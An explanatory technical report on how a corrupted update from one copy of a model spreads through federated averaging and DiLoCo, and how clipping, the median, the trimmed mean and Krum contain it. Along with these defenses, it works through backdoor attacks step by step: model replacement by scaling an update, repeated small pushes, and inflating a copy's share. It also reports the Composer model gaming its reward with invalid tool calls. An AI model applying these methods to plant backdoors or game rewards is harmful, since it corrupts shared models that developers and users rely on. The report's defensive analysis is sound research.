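# How one corrupted copy's update reaches every copy of an AI model, and whether robust aggregation contains it

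## How copies of a model learn separately and are combined again

The developer of an AI model can run many copies of it at once, let each copy learn from its own data, and then merge what the copies learned into a single model that replaces them all. Engineers do this when the data is on millions of phones and should stay there, or when the computers are in data centers too far apart to stay synchronized at every training step. A group at Google named the phone version federated learning in 2016, and much of what researchers know about the security of this kind of training comes from that field.

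A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The merge combines every copy's weights into one model that all the copies receive, so if one copy has picked up something harmful, the merge can spread it to the rest. How much spreads depends heavily on the rule used to combine the weights.

A copy is one running version of the model that learns on its own between merges. Federated learning researchers call it a client or a worker. A copy's update is its weights after learning minus the weights it started from. An update is corrupted if it pushes the merged model toward unwanted behavior, whatever the cause.

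### One round

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic procedure, which runs in rounds. A server holds the shared weights and sends them to a random fraction of the copies. In the paper's experiments, adding more copies beyond a certain point helped little. Each chosen copy trains on its own data and sends back the resulting update, while the raw data stays on the device. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns many updates into one change to the shared model. In the next round, the server sends out the new shared weights, which overwrite the weights of the copies that receive them.

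In symbols, let $w_t$ be the shared weights at the start of round $t$, and suppose $n$ copies take part. Copy $i$ starts from $w_t$, trains, and ends up at $w_t^i$. Its update is $\Delta_i = w_t^i - w_t$, a list of numbers exactly as long as the list of weights. The rule that McMahan and colleagues introduced, federated averaging, takes a weighted mean of the updates:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \,\Delta_i, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = 1$$

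Here $p_i$ is copy $i$'s share in the mean. McMahan and colleagues set it to the copy's share of the training examples, so a phone with 300 examples counts three times as much as a phone with 100. The server step size $\eta$ sets how far the server moves along the averaged update. When $\eta = 1$, as in the original method, the $w_t$ terms cancel and the new shared model is the weighted average of the copies' weights, $\sum_i p_i w_t^i$.

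Suppose two copies of a model start a round with the same weight at 2.0. The first copy trains on 100 examples and moves the weight to 2.4, an update of +0.4. The second trains on 300 examples and moves it to 1.8, an update of −0.2. Their shares of the examples are 0.25 and 0.75, so the averaged update is 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2 = −0.05. With $\eta = 1$, both copies start the next round at 1.95, which is below 2.0 even though the first copy's training raised the weight. In a real model, the same averaging happens for every weight at once.

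Averaging the weights of two neural networks often doesn't produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of two networks performed badly when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Overwriting the copies at the end of each round gives them a common starting point again. This step also delivers a corrupted update to every copy, but a developer can't simply drop it and keep the rest of the method, because without a common starting point the next average might be useless.

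McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the server in the original design does not need to know who sent which update, so phones could send updates through an anonymizing network. They added that the server can and should discard updates after using them. These measures protect the phone owner's privacy, but they make it harder to trace a strange behavior in the shared model to the copy it came from. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems a deployed system must handle, but left them outside the scope of the work.

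### Where developers train this way

Phone keyboards were the original example of this method. The messages people type are private and differ greatly from Wikipedia text. They also need no separate labelling, because the next word a person types is the correct answer for the model to predict. Google's keyboard, Gboard, adopted the method early, and *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) lists three uses: predicting the next word, suggesting characters inline as the user types, and re-ranking candidate words. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone would take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and only in a few rounds a day. The server has little control over the phones and cannot see their data.

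Large language models are too big to send back and forth like this, so organizations fine-tuning one together usually exchange adapters. An adapter leaves the model's original weights frozen and adds a small set of trainable ones. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares to a sticky note of your own changes in a cookbook. If a layer is a grid $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA replaces it with $W + BA$, where $B$ might be 4,096 by 8 and $A$ might be 8 by 4,096. Training then changes 65,536 numbers in that layer instead of about 16.8 million. The round works as before, except that $\Delta_i$ now covers only the adapter.

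If the server averages the $A$ grids and the $B$ grids separately, the product of the two averages is not the average of the copies' changes. With two equally weighted copies, that product is $\tfrac14(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2)$. The two middle terms pair one copy's $B$ with the other's $A$, and neither copy trained those combinations.

The third setting is the training of a large model from scratch across distant sites. In ordinary large-scale training, machines exchange information at every step, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) lets each site train its own copy for $H$ steps before the copies synchronize. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, used $H = 30$ as their standard setting and trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (individual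 weights) with over 100 times less communication. The drop in quality was small and shrank as the models grew. With eight copies, the loss (the model's prediction error) was 3.9% higher than under ordinary training for a 35-million-parameter model and 1.1% higher for a 2.4-billion-parameter model. With two copies of the larger model, the loss was very slightly lower than under ordinary training.

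In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is about what existing connections between data centers can carry. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), describes a central synchronizer that doesn't wait for every site. Once a minimum number have reported, it merges one fragment of the weights and sends the result to all the sites, which overwrite their own versions of that fragment. A site's share in the merge grows with the number of tokens (pieces of text) it has processed, multiplied by its tokens per training step. A site that processed 8 million tokens in four steps therefore counts twice as much as one that processed the same number in eight. The synchronizer takes these counts from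 the sites' own reports, which is fine as long as one company runs all the sites.

The team designed this system to keep a hardware failure at one site from spreading to the others, and it does that very well in simulations with millions of failing chips. A crashed site is easy to handle because it sends nothing. The merging algorithm leaves out sites that are late or offline, but it doesn't check the weights that arrive on time.

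Unlike the formula above, DiLoCo's server step usually has momentum, which carries part of each round's change into the next. Charles and colleagues set the momentum term to 0.9, so one bad update would keep changing the model for many rounds, by a smaller amount each round.

These methods are closely related. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) traces DiLoCo back to federated averaging, through methods that gave the server a more elaborate optimizer. It also connects DiLoCo to model merging, in which people take several fine-tuned versions of the same public model and add up the changes. The usual merging formula is $\theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$, where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\tau_i$ is the change that fine-tuning made to version $i$, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. When every $p_i$ is $1/n$ and $\lambda$ is $\eta/n$,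 this is exactly one round of the formula above, so DiLoCo without momentum is repeated model merging. An experiment that merges a well-behaved model with a badly behaved one therefore also tests a single round, though usually with far more local training than a DiLoCo site does between synchronizations.

### Deployed assistants

As of early 2026, the chat assistants and agents that most people use did not learn this way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that the company deploys its agents with a fixed set of weights, so they do not learn continuously. Millions of them may be running, but he compared them to a single person in many situations, whose alignment stays constant, and said this had made the problem easier. Learning on the job, he said, "would introduce all these new alignment problems." He doubted that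 it was necessary and suggested that doing without it might be one way to keep AI systems safe.

These products mostly seem to learn by storing text. According to Transformer, an assistant that remembers a user is looking up notes in a separate database, and praising it in a chat doesn't change its weights. Transformer considers this a good thing for now, because if all feedback changed the model, bad actors could easily teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training over time. Notes shared by many copies can also spread bad behavior, though by a different route. In late October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static".

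Researchers are trying to change this. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) summarizes a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a language model that adjusts its own weights. When the researchers gave the model a deliberately broken version of itself, it repaired the fault. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that for commercial products the obstacle is largely trust. Before a company lets a deployed model routinely alter itself, it needs good answers about poisoning, forgetting and how to roll back a bad change, among other things.

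At least one product already updates its model's weights from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. An earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as the user types, learned in a similar way from over 400 million requests a day, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025).

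Composer's copies do not learn separately, though. They all run the same weights, and the company pools their experience as data to train one model centrally. A malicious user's feedback enters that pool as a few more examples, so there are no separate updates for an aggregation rule to compare.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, predicts that users and companies will have their own diverging versions of a model's weights, and that developers will find a way to pool these back into the main model. He concedes that pooling may be technically harder than updating one user's weights, but expects someone to solve it eventually. He then asks how a developer would keep users from planting backdoors (behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger) or malicious inclinations in the base model.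 He offers no answer, and notes that almost all current alignment techniques aim to make a frozen set of weights behave well.

Cost also seems to be a reason for everyone except big organizations to share one pooled model. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it serves more than 2,400 streams of text at once from the same weights. One person with a private set of weights might pay a hundred times more for computing. Patel sees this as an advantage for big organizations, which have enough traffic of their own to run a private version efficiently.

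### Where a corrupted update comes from

Patel's question is about malicious users, but an update can go bad in three quite different ways.

An attacker may control the copy itself, for example by running altered software on a phone or by joining a training run that is open to anyone. This attacker can skip the training and send any list of numbers. The attacker knows the starting point, because the server has just sent out $w_t$, and probably knows or can guess the aggregation rule. The attacker can then choose a result and look for an update that produces it while still passing for an ordinary one. Computer scientists call a copy that may send anything a Byzantine copy.

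An attacker may instead control only some of the data. The copy still runs the developer's code, but it learns from documents or feedback that the attacker planted. The training procedure turns that text into an update, using a learning rate and a number of steps that the attacker doesn't set. A skilled attacker who has the model can rehearse the training and pick the text that works best, but this still gives much less control than writing the update directly.

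A copy's goals can also drift away from what its developers intended without an attacker, because of what it happens to learn from during deployment. Composer provides two mild cases. The company at first threw away examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled request to read a file or run a command. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided a bad score. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalized code it hadn't written. That habit would have made it edit far less often if Jackson and colleagues hadn't noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

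Only an attacker who controls a copy can choose its update to defeat the aggregation rule. A rule that discards unusually large updates may catch crude data poisoning or a copy that has drifted far, but do nothing against an attacker who knows the rule and stays just under the limit. Theorists mostly study Byzantine copies because a guarantee that holds against every possible update also holds against updates from poisoned data and drift.

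Such guarantees hold only if few copies are bad. This is often a reasonable assumption about attacks, because an attacker has to pay for each additional phone or account. Drift is not limited in this way. The flaws in Composer's reward applied to every conversation it had, so if its copies had been learning separately, most of them could have drifted in the same direction at the same time.

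## What averaging does with one corrupted update

When $n$ copies count equally and the server step size is 1, federated averaging adds each update to the shared model at weight $1/n$. Suppose ten copies take part in a round. Nine learn nothing relevant, and the tenth learns a bad behavior that moves its weights a distance $d$ from the shared model. Averaging moves the shared weights by $d/10$, and the server sends the result to every copy, overwriting its local weights. All ten copies, including the tenth, now deviate from the original shared model by $d/10$. These deviations still add up to $d$, so averaging has spread the deviation without reducing the total.

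Behavior doesn't shrink in proportion to the weight change, though, and a small enough share of the change may produce almost none of the behavior. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this on image classifiers with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One client trained on images with a 24-pixel pattern in the corner, to teach the model to put any image with that pattern into a class the attacker chose. After a single ordinary update from this client, the shared model put only 0.07% to 2.7% of the test images with the pattern into that class, depending on the dataset.

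Dilution is decent protection for a single round if one copy has drifted by itself or has learned from a few planted documents, but it gives no protection against someone who controls what the copy sends. Experiments covered later in the report measure dilution for misaligned behavior in language models.

### One sender can dictate the average

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) considered every rule of the form

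$$F(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

where $V_i$ is whatever copy $i$ sends and the $\lambda_i$ are fixed numbers, none of them zero. Federated averaging is the case where $\lambda_i$ is copy $i$'s share $p_i$. They proved that a single Byzantine copy can make $F$ equal to any vector $U$ at all. Let copy $n$ be the Byzantine one, and let it send

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n} U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} V_i$$

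The server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$. The first term becomes $U$, and the second becomes minus the sum of the other copies' contributions. Adding those contributions cancels the second term and leaves $U$, which completes the proof.

Suppose four copies with equal shares each send an update for one weight. Three honest copies (ones that run the developer's code on uncorrupted data) send +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3, which sum to 0.4. The attacker wants the shared weight to fall by 1.0, so the corrupted copy sends 4 × (−1.0) − 0.4 = −4.4. The average of the four updates is then exactly −1.0.

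A developer can't fix this by changing each copy's share of the average. If the server gives the corrupted copy a share of one in a million, the attacker can send an update a million times larger. A share of zero would work, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would have to know which copy is corrupted.

The exact cancellation requires the attacker to know what everyone else is sending. Blanchard and colleagues assume this because they want guarantees against the worst case. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, make the same assumption and find that one bad machine can completely skew the average. They add that averaging a randomly chosen subset of the updates wouldn't help, but this is because they assume the attacker also knows the server's random choices in advance, which is a strong assumption for an attacker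 with one hacked phone.

Any rule that tolerates a Byzantine copy must be non-linear, meaning that an update's influence depends on how it compares with the others. Blanchard and colleagues proposed one such rule, Krum, in the same paper.

### Model replacement

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can backdoor the shared model without seeing the other updates. In the paper's method, called model replacement, the attacker trains a model $X$ that does the normal task well and contains a backdoor, then tries to make the server adopt $X$ as the next shared model.

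The derivation is short, and García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, give a clean version of it. With equal shares, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i$$

An attacker who sent the plain difference $X - w_t$ would see it shrink by a factor of $\eta/n$. The attacker therefore multiplies it by $n/\eta$ beforehand and sends $\frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t)$. Putting this into the formula gives

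$$w_{t+1} = w_t + (X - w_t) + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_i = X + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_i$$

The new shared model is the attacker's model $X$ plus the average update from the honest copies. Late in training, the honest updates are small and point in different directions, so they mostly cancel, and every copy starts the next round from a model very close to $X$. With ten copies and a server step size of 1, the attacker only has to multiply its update by ten. If several attackers take part in the same round, they can split the enlarged update between them.

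The attacker may not know $n$ or $\eta$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising the factor a little each round and checking whether the backdoor has appeared in the shared model, which the server sends back. They found that the factor doesn't need to be precise, because factors smaller than $n/\eta$ still gave high backdoor accuracy and much larger ones didn't break the model's ordinary performance. The attacker can rely less on honest updates cancelling out. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that the honest deviations did not cancel in their training runs, so they tuned the factor by hand, between 1 and the number of clients. They needed higher values when the clients' data was more alike.

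Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried the attack on two tasks. The first was image classification on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with 100 participants and ten of them in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. An unaltered photo of such a car is enough to trigger the backdoor. The second task was next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with 83,293 participants and 100 in each round. The attacker wanted the model to finish certain sentences with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". In both tasks, the factor needed to cancel the averaging was about 100.

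One attacker introduced a backdoor in a single round by scaling its update. Backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% right after the attack, and accuracy on the normal task didn't drop. When the attacker only poisoned the training data and didn't scale the update, one round wasn't enough to introduce the backdoor.

The backdoors then faded at very different speeds. Even a fairly poor one, which completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. In the image task, backdoor accuracy fell after the attack and then rose again without further action by the attacker, apparently because the attack had moved the shared model to a region where ordinary training tended to lead back to the backdoor. Early in training, honest updates are large and soon overwrite a backdoor, but one planted near the end tended to last.

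These models were small by today's standards, with 2.7 million parameters for images and 10 million for text, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on size. Later groups have reproduced the effect in image classifiers. When Nguyen and colleagues scaled their single update by 100, backdoor accuracy averaged about 99% or more on all four datasets, up from under 3%. After 100 further rounds, it was still near 70% on CIFAR-10 but close to zero on the other three.

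Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this attack. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) accepts that it can be highly effective but considers it less realistic in practice, because it assumes a stronger attacker and is harder to carry out. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, treat a backdoor combined with model replacement as their main threat. The danger depends mainly on whether the server checks the size of each update. An update multiplied by 100 should stand out, but many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot see that one of them was enormous.

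### Capping the length of an update

The obvious countermeasure is to limit how large an update can be. Treat the update as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight, and let $\|\Delta_i\|$ be its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Norm clipping replaces each update with

$$\Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

The server leaves an update shorter than $C$ unchanged and shrinks a longer one to length $C$, keeping its direction. With equal shares and a step size of 1, one copy can then move the shared model by at most $C/n$ in a round, whatever it sends. Blanchard and colleagues' proof no longer applies, because the number by which the server multiplies an update now depends on the update itself.

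The technique comes from privacy research. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, wanted to hide whether any particular person's messages had been used to train a keyboard model. They clipped each person's update so that nobody could affect the average by more than a known amount, then added enough random noise to mask an effect of that size. *DP-LAC* (2026) describes these two steps as still the core of the standard algorithm for private federated learning. Limiting how much the model reveals about one participant also limits how much damage that participant can do, so developers who clip for privacy also get some security.

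In the original design, each phone clips its own update before sending it, but an attacker who controls the phone will skip that step. The server therefore has to enforce the limit, but under secure aggregation it can't see individual updates. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) note that a phone could send a cryptographic proof that its update is within bounds, but they describe doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

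The bound of $C/n$ also assumes that the server applies the average without momentum. With DiLoCo's usual momentum of 0.9, the total effect of one clipped update would grow to ten times its first effect over the following rounds, unless other updates counteract it.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round, one of them an attacker. The attacker knew the clipping bound and wanted the model to classify certain people's sevens as ones. For most of the training, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. The attack succeeded with a bound of 5 but failed with a bound of 3, which caused almost no loss on the normal task. Because each update was averaged with 29 others, the attacker could move the shared model by about 0.17 per round under the first bound and 0.1 under the second, so the difference between a successful and a failed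 attack was quite small. Adding a little random noise to the updates helped against the attack when the bound was 5.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion on the Reddit task. With 1,000 participants in a round, the attack still worked under clipping and noise if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. Bounds tight enough to stop it also made the model noticeably worse at predicting words. Part of the difference between the two results surely comes from the number of attackers in a round, which was 50 here and one in Sun and colleagues' work. Sun and colleagues also let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the sevens under attack, so the honest updates counteracted the attacker's.

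### Many small pushes

Clipping limits what an attacker can do in one round, but training has hundreds or thousands of rounds, and an attacker who takes part repeatedly can spread the attack over many of them. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one unscaled update from a single attacker had almost no effect, but when the attacker sent such updates in every round for 200 rounds, average backdoor accuracy reached between 86% and 99%, depending on the dataset.

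*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested clipping against both kinds of attack, with the attacker controlling 10% of the clients. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut the success rate of a single-round scaled attack from 99.4% to zero. Against unscaled poisoning repeated over 300 rounds, it cut the success rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%. On a handwriting dataset, the repeated attack succeeded slightly more often with clipping (66.9%) than without it (65.2%). This is expected, because clipping barely changes a poisoned update of normal length.

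A toy model shows what decides the outcome. It is a deliberate simplification and describes no real system. Let $s_t$ be how far the shared model has moved in one unwanted direction at the start of round $t$. One corrupted copy pushes by the full $C$ in that direction every round. Each of the $n-1$ honest copies, by training on its own data, undoes a fraction $r$ of the existing shift, so its update contains a push of $-r s_t$. With equal shares and a step size of 1, averaging gives

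$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \frac{C}{n} - \frac{n-1}{n}\, r\, s_t$$

The shift stops growing when the last two terms cancel, which happens at

$$s^* = \frac{C}{(n-1)\,r}$$

With ten copies and $C = 1$, starting from no shift at all, the numbers look like this:

| Fraction $r$ each honest copy undoes | Shift after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
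| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 | never |

The first round is identical in all three cases, so a one-round test can't distinguish them. After that, how the shift grows depends on $r$. If the honest copies' data strongly contradicts the unwanted behavior, the shift levels off at about what the attacker can add in two rounds, however long the attack lasts. If their data has no bearing on the behavior, as with a trigger that no honest copy encounters, the shift grows by $C/n$ every round without limit, so clipping only slows the attack.

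The same number, $r$, determines how fast the model recovers. Once an honest copy replaces the attacker, the shift shrinks by a fraction $r$ each round. It halves in one round when $r$ is 0.5, halves in about 14 rounds when $r$ is 0.05, and never shrinks when $r$ is zero.

The experiments fit this picture fairly well. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors faded fastest when they were close to what honest participants already had in their data, such as green cars and common phrases. In their word model, 94% of the weights were entries for individual words, and a participant's training changed only the entries for words that the participant had used. For a rare trigger, $r$ was therefore close to zero. Sun and colleagues, whose honest participants held correct examples, found that attacks became much weaker when the attacker controlled under 1% of the participants, because several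 clean rounds then passed between attacks.

The server step size $\eta$ multiplies both the push and the correction, so in the toy model it changes how fast the shift settles but not $s^*$. Similarly, Dao and colleagues observed that with a larger step size the backdoor took hold faster and reached a higher success rate during the attack, but also faded faster afterwards. They recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

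If $f$ corrupted copies all push in the same direction, the shift settles at $fC/((n-f)r)$. With $r = 0.05$, going from one corrupted copy out of ten to three raises the shift from $2.2C$ to $8.6C$, because each additional corrupted copy also replaces a good one. Drift shared by many copies can therefore cause a disproportionately large shift.

The model greatly simplifies real networks by tracking a single direction and keeping $r$ constant. It also doesn't include a threshold for how large a shift must be to change behavior noticeably. A limit of 0.22 might be harmless in one network and enough for a working backdoor in another.

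In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that attackers can always hold the model away from the best solution if the aggregation rule doesn't track what each copy sent in earlier rounds. The attackers do this by hiding a small push inside the normal random variation between honest updates and repeating it every round. The remaining error is at least of the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of Byzantine copies, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest updates, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the training objective pulls the model back towards its best point. $\mu$ plays much the same part as $r$ in the toy model, and the error grows without limit as $\mu$ goes to zero. The result covers nearly every popular rule, including the median and Krum, but it concerns attackers who want to make the model worse overall,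 not those who plant backdoors.

### What raises one copy's share

The analysis so far assumes that each copy counts for $1/n$. Federated averaging as originally designed weights copies by how much data they have, and the server usually can't check the amounts they report. Suppose nine honest phones report 100 examples each, and an attacker falsely reports 900. The attacker's share rises from a tenth to a half. With clipping, the most the attacker can move the shared model in a round rises from $C/10$ to $C/2$. Without clipping, the attacker can replace the model by scaling its update by only 2 rather than 10, so the update looks much less suspicious.

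Wu and colleagues and Dao and colleagues gave every client the same weight for this reason. The drawback is that a phone with 20 messages then counts as much as one with 2,000. In their privacy paper, McMahan and colleagues compromised by letting a copy's weight grow with its number of examples up to a cap. A copy that lies about its count can claim the cap but gains nothing by claiming more. The synchronizer in Decoupled DiLoCo would need something like this if its sites ever belonged to different companies.

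When each round uses only a sample of the copies, the $n in $C/n$ is the size of that sample, which can be a tiny part of the total. Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic phone system might have ten million users or more and pick 100 to 1,000 of them each round. A picked phone then has a weight of between 1/1,000 and 1/100 in that round, although it is only one in ten million of the population. Because it will hardly ever be picked, its average influence over a long training run is no greater than if every phone took part in every round. But its influence is concentrated in the rounds when it is picked, which suits an attack that needs only one round.

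Small samples also make rounds with a high share of malicious copies more common. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten copies at random, about 7% of rounds will include three or more malicious ones. If it picks 100, fewer than one round in a million should be at least 30% malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) finds that sampling raises the effective fraction of Byzantine clients that an aggregation rule must withstand. Larger samples help, but the paper finds that the gains shrink past a certain sample size.

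## How the median, the trimmed mean and Krum work

Robust aggregation rules compare the updates with one another, unlike norm clipping, which handles each update on its own. Under these rules, an update far from the rest loses most of its influence. To apply them, the server needs access to each individual update, which secure aggregation normally prevents.

Let $n$ be the number of copies that send an update in a round, and $f$ the number of Byzantine copies among them. The server doesn't know which copies are Byzantine. Suppose seven copies each send an update for a single weight. Six are honest and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, which average 1.0. The seventh is corrupted and sends −20. The mean of all seven is −2.0, so the corrupted copy has reversed the direction of the change.

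### The median and the trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes two rules that treat each weight separately. To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the $n$ values that the copies sent for each weight and keeps the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even.

For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server sorts the values in the same way, deletes the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest:

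$$\text{TM}_k = \frac{1}{n-2f} \sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} \Delta_{(j),k}$$

Here $\Delta_{(j),k}$ is the $j$-th smallest value that any copy sent for weight $k$.

In sorted order, the seven updates are −20, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The median is the fourth value, 1.0. With $f = 1$, the trimmed mean drops −20 and 1.2 and averages the other five, which gives 0.96. This is slightly low because the server dropped an honest value from the top as well as the corrupted one from the bottom. The trimmed mean would be the same if the corrupted copy had sent −20 million.

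Both rules let corrupted copies shift the result only within the range of the honest values. If fewer than half the copies are corrupted, the median always has an honest value at or below it and another at or above it. The same is true of any corrupted value that survives trimming, because there are at least $f$ values on each side of it and at most $f-1$ of them can come from other corrupted copies.

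Because the server handles each weight separately, it may delete a copy's value for one weight and keep its value for the next. The result is usually an update that no copy sent. This can go wrong even without an attacker. If three honest copies each raise a different weight by 1 and leave the other two alone, the median change is zero for all three weights, so the shared model stays the same.

The developer needs to know $f$, or an upper bound on it, to use the trimmed mean but not the median. Suppose a second copy in the example is corrupted and sends −20 instead of 0.8, while the server still trims one value from each end. One −20 remains, and the trimmed mean falls to −3.2, while the median is still 1.0. Trimming too many values is safer than trimming too few, but as Yin and colleagues note, it can make the result less accurate, because the server discards more honest values. With four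 copies and one value trimmed from each end, the trimmed mean and the median are identical, as *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out.

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits divided at random among 40 machines. Two machines trained on wrong labels, with every 0 marked as a 9, every 1 as an 8 and so on, so their updates were moderate in size and harder to spot than an update of −20. A simple classifier trained with plain averaging was right 88.0% of the time without the bad machines and 76.8% with them. The median brought accuracy back to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%. The test was easy in one respect, because the random division gave all the honest machines very similar data.

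### Krum and MultiKrum

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, uses one copy's entire update as the change for the round. It is meant to choose the update closest to the others, but the obvious way of doing this fails.

If the server simply picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, two corrupted copies can work together to get one of their updates chosen. Suppose five honest copies send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8, one corrupted copy sends −95, and the other sends −15. The −95 won't be chosen, but it pulls the mean of all seven updates to −15. The mean is always the point with the smallest total squared distance, so the server chooses −15.

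Another option is to search every possible group of $n - f$ updates for the most tightly packed one. Blanchard and colleagues considered this more robust but far too slow. With 100 copies, 30 of them corrupted, there are about $3 \times 10^{25}$ groups to check.

Krum is a compromise that ignores distant updates but needs only the distances between pairs, of which 100 copies have 4,950. The server proceeds as follows:

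1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates, counting all the weights together.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to that update's $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbors. This sum is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the others. If there is a tie, the copy with the smallest identification number wins.

In the original example, with $n = 7$ and $f = 1$, each score covers four neighbors. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.06, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.07, and those of 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.18. The corrupted −20 scores about 1,751, so Krum picks 1.0. Krum also rejects the pair of attackers above. With $f = 2$, each score covers three neighbors, so the score of the attacker at −15 includes the squared distances to at least two honest updates about 16 away.

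Krum can still choose a corrupted update, but only if it is close to honest ones, because its score must be at least as low as every honest update's. An honest update's score leaves out the $f+1$ updates farthest from it. At most $f$ updates are corrupted, so at least one of those left out is honest, and every neighbor counted in the score is at least as close as that one. Blanchard and colleagues used this to bound the chosen update's distance from the true direction in terms of the distances between honest updates alone.

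The proof for Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$. At most $f$ of an update's $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors can be corrupted, so this condition ensures that at least one of them is honest. With seven copies, Krum can tolerate up to two corrupted ones. If the developer sets $f = 3$, each score covers only two neighbors, so three corrupted copies that all send −20 each score zero, the best possible score, and Krum picks −20.

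The server can still compute Krum when the condition fails, as long as each update has at least one neighbor to count. The aircraft-engine paper used Krum this way with four clients. Krum worked well in its experiments, but the paper states that the theorem doesn't cover so few clients.

Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the condition could be weaker. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee for every $n > 2f$, using a slight variant of Krum that counts one more neighbor. With three corrupted copies out of seven, each corrupted update of −20 must then count an honest update about 20 away, so the variant selects an honest update.

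Krum discards much of what the copies learned, because the shared model receives only one copy's update. MultiKrum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Setting $m = 1$ gives Krum, and $m = n$ gives plain averaging (*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, 2026). The developer has to choose $m$ as well as $f$, and common choices for $m$ are $n-f$ and $n-f-2$. With $m = 6$ in the example, MultiKrum averages the six honest updates and gets exactly 1.0.

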